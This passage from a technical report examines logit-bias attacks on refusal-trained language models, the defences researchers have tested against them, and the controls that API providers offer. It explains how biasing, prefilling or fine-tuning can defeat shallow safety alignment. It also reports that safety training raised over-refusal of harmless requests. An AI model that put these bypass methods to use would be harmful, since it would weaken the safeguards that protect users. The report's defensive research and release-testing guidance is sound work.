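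With the rule-based score, the average share of safe responses over five sets of multi-message attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The system prompt without training gave averages of 66.3% and 71.8%. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, with safe response rates of 58.5% and 75.2%.

The safer models also refused more harmless requests. On alarming but harmless questions like those Zhang and colleagues used, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. For a medical or security service, these extra refusals could matter more than the gain in safety.

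None of this involved logit bias, but several of the researchers' other tests are relevant to it. When they overwrote the model's decision with one to comply, the untrained models' safety collapsed, while the trained models stayed far safer, so the training had affected the reply as well as the decision. Random sampling at various temperatures almost never switched a trained model's decision to complying. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling rarely picks an unlikely token, whereas a large bias can make that token almost certain.

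The main objection is that the decision is a fixed label in a predictable place, which makes it an obvious target for anyone who can alter logits. An attacker can also leave the decision alone and change the text that follows. When Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse and then prefilled harmful text, every model became less safe as the prefill got longer, and trained Qwen models lost most of their advantage over untrained ones. They state that the method isn't meant to stop an attacker who can write into the model's answer.

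An operator could reduce this exposure by generating the assessment and decision without the user's bias and applying the bias only to the reply. The user could still manipulate the reply, so it would need its own check.

### Fixing the first token

Another approach takes less computation and uses shallow safety alignment directly. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals and counted how often each token came first. For every later request, harmful or not, the software samples the first token according to those frequencies, and the model generates the rest normally. All eight models they examined, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, most often began refusals with the same common word. That word can also begin a helpful answer, so harmless requests mostly still work.

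In tests of eight prompt-based jailbreaks on four small models, the method often cut the attacks' success rate to near zero, though some attacks that disguise the request still succeeded in 34% to 46% of cases. The researchers measured success by searching for refusal phrases, which is generally a poor measure, but two people checked 50 apparently harmless answers per model and found no harmful continuations. The method added about 2% to Llama 2's response time. Its main drawback was worse performance on tasks that need a fixed format. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming test fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even though the researchers removed the introductory text that the forced word produced.

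The method should resist logit bias for only one token, which the software draws from a stored list without using the model's logits. A bias has no effect on that token unless the service also adds the bias to the list. But if the token is a word that can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer, the next few tokens determine which one the model gives, and the bias applies to those tokens.

### What survives in downloaded weights

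The defences differ in who can switch them off.

| Defence | Where it acts | If someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper safety training | Weights | Stays until further training removes it |
| Strategic Deflection | Weights | Stays until further training removes it |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Decoding software | The user can leave it out |
| ShallowDefend | Weights and system prompt | The training stays, but the user can drop the prompt or overwrite the decision |
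| Fixed first token | Decoding software | The user can leave it out |

Defences in the decoding software suit a hosted service because the operator can add them without retraining the model, and customers can't remove them. An open-weight release includes only the defences trained into the model. Combining the two kinds makes sense for a hosted service. Deflection would make harmful text less common, and a probe could catch some of what remains, although none of these studies tested that combination.

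### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against an existing attack may fail once attackers adapt to it, so it matters whether the researchers tried to break their own method. The evidence on this is limited. Rachidy and colleagues measured deflection against plain requests and one fixed form of logit manipulation. Qi and colleagues write that future adaptive attacks may defeat deeper training. Ma and colleagues used scripted attacks that don't react to the model's replies, and list adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested a much wider range of attacks (long prefills, four established prompt attacks and harmful fine-tuning), but these were designed to produce harmful text, not to hide it from a probe.

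Gu and colleagues test adaptive attacks, but their method is meant for attacks through the text of the prompt. Robustness in those tests would therefore be little evidence of robustness against a user who can change the logits after the first token.

Rachidy and colleagues' 8.5% success rate is therefore best read as the result of using an attack built to defeat refusals against a model that no longer relies on them. An attacker who knew about the deflection would have reason to change the attack, which could make the rate much higher.

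### Why training alone can't stop someone with full control

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, however much training has lowered its logit. Someone who controls decoding can make any token the most likely at any step, so for any text, some sequence of changes will make the model produce it, regardless of how the model was trained.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because an attacker who picks every token is writing the text and learns nothing from the model. The danger comes from attackers who choose a few tokens and let the model supply the knowledge they lack. Training can make this harder by teaching the model to rank harmless continuations above harmful ones at more points in the answer, which is how deflection protects against a fixed list of penalties. The attacker then has to intervene more often and know more about what a correct answer looks like.

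An attacker who controls the weights can avoid most of that difficulty by retraining the model and then decoding normally. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' deepened Llama 2 to 55.2%. The ordinary version reached 88.9%, so deeper training provided some resistance but not enough to rely on. Any-Depth Alignment's probe still caught about 90% of harmful continuations in Gemma 2 after harmful fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights has no reason to run the probe.

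Qi and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of a model's answers. With this method, fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised the ordinary Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning could use this method for every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the standard one.

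## Who can set a logit bias today, and how can services limit the risk?

In late 2026, anyone who runs an open-weight model can set a logit bias, while customers of the leading commercial models have fewer and fewer ways to do so. OpenAI still documents the setting, but many of the models that accepted it are being shut down. Most of OpenAI's newer models reason before they answer, and Microsoft lists logit bias as unsupported for models of this type.

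### Where callers can set it

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference for its Chat Completions interface, still gives the logit bias range as -100 to 100. It warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. The older chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. The GPT-5 chat model that accepted a logit bias in a developer's test, posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, was scheduled to shut down in July. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which answer without a reasoning stage, remain available.

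OpenAI recommends a different interface, called Responses, for new projects. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, and its sample output from Responses lists temperature and top-p but not logit bias, which suggests that the interface lacks the setting. Several GPT-6 models can use tools only through Responses, so many developers will have to switch to it.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top-p and doesn't return token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the same settings on the other GPT-6 models unless they switch reasoning off, which three of those models allow. Neither document mentions logit bias, so a developer who wants to use it on one of those three models has to test whether it works.

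Microsoft's documentation is clearer and lists logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. The page covers releases from o1 to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and a July 2025 version also listed the setting as unsupported. Microsoft's general API reference still includes the field, so its presence there doesn't show that a particular model accepts it.

Neither company explains why, and there is little reason to assume the motive was safety. Microsoft's list of unsupported settings also includes an old setting that limits answer length, which has nothing to do with refusals. A technical explanation is at least as plausible. Reasoning models write a long hidden text before the answer, and a bias applied at every step would distort that text too.

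Anthropic's interface has traditionally offered temperature, top-k and top-p, but not logit bias. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that version 1.0 of its Python library, released in August 2026, dropped those three settings. Google's Gemini interface has also offered temperature, top-p and repetition penalties but not logit bias, though developers may need to check the current reference for their model.

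For open-weight models, whoever runs the software controls who can set a logit bias. vLLM and llama.cpp both support the setting, so people who run a model themselves can use any value. A company that rents out access to the same model can let customers use the setting, restrict it or remove it. Hosts don't always make their choice obvious. For example, one endpoint accepted a ban of -100 but ignored it.

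### Anthropic's removal of prefilling

Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, a different way of controlling how an answer begins. In 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role-play. Claude 4.6 models reject requests that use it, with the error message "This model does not support assistant message prefill," which a user posted in June 2026 in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. Anthropic's migration guidance points developers instead to system prompts and structured outputs (answers that must fit a format defined in advance).

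The removal also applies to Claude models on other companies' platforms. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from the software vendor Agno, describes a fix Agno had to make for Amazon's and Google's versions as well as Anthropic's own.

Callers can still ask Claude to begin with certain words, but the model can decline. This blocks the most direct way to carry out the prefilling attacks that worked so well on open-weight models. It also limits research. Zhang and colleagues prefilled Claude Sonnet 4's answers to measure how long it kept refusing, but outside researchers can't repeat that test on newer Claude models through the public interface.

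Anthropic has since removed more of the caller's control. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, callers can no longer switch off the model's reasoning or force it to use a tool. The service also checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block, and by default, it rejects altered conversations from newer accounts. The document gives no safety reason for these changes.

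### Limits a service can set

The simplest control is to withhold logit bias completely. Developers then lose direct word bans and fine adjustments of style, but they can replace some uses. Structured outputs can restrict an answer to a set of labels, and a program can search finished text for an unwanted word and request a new version. A format that permits only "yes" and "no" still needs an extra label for other cases, as does a large bias on those two words. OpenAI's reply format also has a separate field for refusals, which helps programs recognise them. Withholding logit bias does not prevent jailbreaks that work through the prompt.

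A service can instead allow biases only on tokens it has approved. A recipe site might approve "microwave" and the digits it uses as category labels. This rules out open-ended uses, such as letting players of a game ban any word they dislike. Staff also have to rebuild the list whenever the model's vocabulary changes. The service still has to cap the size of each bias, because a large positive bias on any approved token makes every other token less likely, including those that begin refusals.

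How low that cap should be depends on the gap between the leading refusal token and the leading compliant one. Callers can penalise the first and boost the second, so a cap of c lets them close the gap by up to 2c. The table applies this to the typical gaps that Li and Liu measured in three small models. A negative gap favours complying.

| Model | No bias | Cap of 1 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
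| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 | -0.5 | -8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.7 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.8 | 12.8 | 4.8 |

A cap of 1 leaves most of the protection in place for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. It would also block OpenAI's example, which needed a bias of 5 to make "microwave" appear often enough. At a cap of 5, Llama's refusal token is still about 15 times as likely as its compliant one, but someone who sends the same request 20 times will probably get at least one compliant opening. The table gives medians, so half of the requests have smaller gaps. But it compares only two tokens, and a model with several likely ways to begin a refusal loses less protection. A service therefore has to test its own model to choose a cap.

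Limiting the number of entries stops callers from getting around a ban on negative values. Without a limit, they could list the whole vocabulary and raise every token but one by 5, which has exactly the same effect as lowering that one by 5. But a limit restricts developers more than it might seem to. If each word has three spellings, as "suddenly" did in AI Dungeon, ten entries cover about three words. A low limit also doesn't protect refusals by itself, since a few entries would be enough to affect both of Llama 2's stock refusals.

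An application can also keep the whole table on its server. It discards any bias sent from a user's device and adds its own before it calls the model. Users then can't customise the output unless the developer offers a few tested presets. The developer can still put a harmful entry in the table by mistake. Anyone who obtains the application's API key (the password that identifies it to the provider) can bypass the server and send any bias the provider accepts. In September 2026 OpenAI began letting developers set expiry dates for these keys, which limits how long a stolen key works.

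Services can log the use of the setting without taking any features away from developers, though they have to store and protect the logs. Each record should include the conversation and the bias table, or a reference to a stored copy of the table. Someone also has to read the logs, which reveal misuse only after it has happened. OpenAI accepts a "safety identifier" of up to 64 characters for each end user, and suggests scrambling a username or email address to create one that doesn't reveal the user's identity. Its safety dashboard groups blocked requests by this identifier but covers only the Responses interface, so a developer who uses logit bias through Chat Completions needs separate logs.

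The last option is to give more access to customers the provider trusts. OpenAI already does this for some models. Its Daybreak programme, described in the OpenAI changelog, gives approved security teams one tier for most defensive work and a second, separately approved tier for tasks such as testing exploits. Its Rosalind models for biology are open only to approved organisations. A provider could similarly allow everyone a narrow range of logit biases and vetted customers a wider one. Small developers and independent researchers would probably find it hardest to qualify. Vetting also doesn't stop an approved customer from making a mistake or losing an API key.

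None of these limits covers the information a service sends back. Returning token probabilities can create a separate risk, because callers can see from them how close a model is to giving a different answer.

A reasonable default for a public service is to withhold logit bias from end users and keep a small, capped table of biases on the server. Few applications need more, and the table is short enough to test every entry.

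### Why the filter should be separate from the model

A filter with its own settings still works when a caller sets a logit bias on the model that writes the answer, so it can catch harmful text that refusal training would normally have prevented.

Commercial services now offer several such filters. Microsoft combines the OpenAI models it hosts with its own content filters and abuse detection. Its sample output reports separate results for the prompt and the answer, with a severity level for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI lets developers add moderation of the input, the output or both, in either "score" or "block" mode. Scores protect users only if the application acts on them. The moderation setting is sent in the same request as logit bias, so an application that forwards every field from its users could let them weaken the moderation too.

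Anthropic runs safety classifiers with Claude Opus 5.5, including one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When they decline a request, the service reports the refusal in a status field and names the policy area, so a program can detect the refusal however the answer is worded. But the response carries the code for a successful request, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

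Filters make mistakes, and a bias can increase the number of harmful answers that get past them even if the filters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Refusals that fail | Harmful answers written | Share the filter misses | Harmful answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Bias weakens refusals | 60% | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
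| Bias also changes the wording | 60% | 6,000 | 10% | 600 |

The filter stops 95% of harmful answers in both of the first two rows, but users receive 60 times as many in the second row. In the third row, the bias has also pushed the answers into wording that the filter handles less well. A filter is good as a second layer of protection, but it can't make up for the loss of the model's own refusals.

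Filters also look for particular kinds of content. If an answer about a painkiller omits the maximum dose, a filter for hateful, sexual or violent content will let it through. A service needs a separate check to catch missing warnings.

The position of a filter also matters, because only a check on the output can detect how a decoding setting affects the answer. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced inference hooks, a test feature that holds each prompt until a business customer's own security server allows or rejects it. According to Anthropic, this check takes place before the model runs. It can stop a request that looks dangerous, but there is no answer yet for it to check.

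### Hosted and open-weight models

A provider can enforce these controls only on a model it hosts. People who download an open-weight model can remove the cap, skip the filter and add any number to any logit.

A licence can forbid this without technically preventing it. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore judge its safety without counting on any limit or filter shipped with it. If the model would be too dangerous without its refusals, restricting logit bias in the official software won't make the release acceptable.

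Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company or an application, so the difference is smaller for them. The company can protect its customers the same way the provider of a closed model can, but it can't stop others from offering the same weights without restrictions.

Full control also helps researchers. Most measurements of shallow alignment and logit manipulation come from open-weight models, because researchers could read and change their logits. Closed services reduce the opportunities for misuse, but outsiders have to rely more on the provider's own tests.

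### A release test

A service that permits any logit bias should test safety across the whole permitted range before release, and not only at the default settings.

Suppose a library's chatbot must decline to reveal what other readers have borrowed. The library lets branches adjust the style with biases between -2 and 2 on 40 approved tokens. The staff can't test every combination, so they choose 20 settings:

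- no bias
- the tables that branches already use
- the largest permitted penalties and the largest permitted boosts, separately and together
- several tables that a colleague has designed to make the chatbot fail

The staff also test a few intermediate bias values, because greedy sampling and top-p can make the output change abruptly at a particular bias. They test each setting at the lowest and highest temperatures the service allows. They send the same 500 invented requests under every setting and score the answers by meaning.

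They also fix the pass mark in advance. The library wants the chatbot to decline at least 95% of such requests under every setting. A measured rate of 95% isn't enough, because the true rate could be lower. The usual 95% margin of error for a measured share p on n requests is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a measured rate of 97% on 500 requests, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 95.5% and 98.5%. The staff therefore allow at most 15 wrong answers out of 500. A setting with a true rate of 95% would pass by luck about 2% of the time. With 200 requests, the margin would be 2.4 points, so a measured rate of 97% would not rule out a true rate below 95%.

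Staff can compare the worst setting with the unbiased chatbot by running the same requests through both and counting the results that changed. Suppose the chatbot gives 8 wrong answers without a bias and 15 under the worst setting, so its rate of correct refusals falls from 98.4% to 97%. Ten requests changed from a correct refusal to a wrong answer, and three changed the other way. The fall is 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if each run had used different requests. The setting passes, but it may have made the chatbot almost 3 points worse. If the library considers that too much, it needs to test more requests or allow a narrower range of bias.

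Requiring every setting to pass means the test can fail even when all the settings are good. A setting with a true rate of 98% still fails about 5% of the time. If all 20 settings were that good and their results were independent, there would be only about a 38% chance that all of them passed. Lowering the pass mark after a failure would defeat the purpose of the test, so it is better to use more requests from the start.

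A 95% standard would be far too lenient for severe harms. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 500 requests, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.6%. A persistent user can also try many times, so for requests that risk severe harm, the staff should collect several answers to each one and count the request as failed if any answer is harmful.

The staff run the tests once with the output filter off, to measure how the bias affects the model, and once with it on, to measure what reaches the user. If the service sends declined requests to a second model, as Anthropic's fallback option does, that model has to pass the tests too.

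Finally, someone should use an ordinary customer account to send a bias above the cap, a bias on an unapproved token and a table with too many entries. The service should reject all three with an error. Staff need to repeat the whole test whenever the model, its vocabulary, the filter or the decoding software changes, because any of these changes can alter the effect of a bias that passed before.
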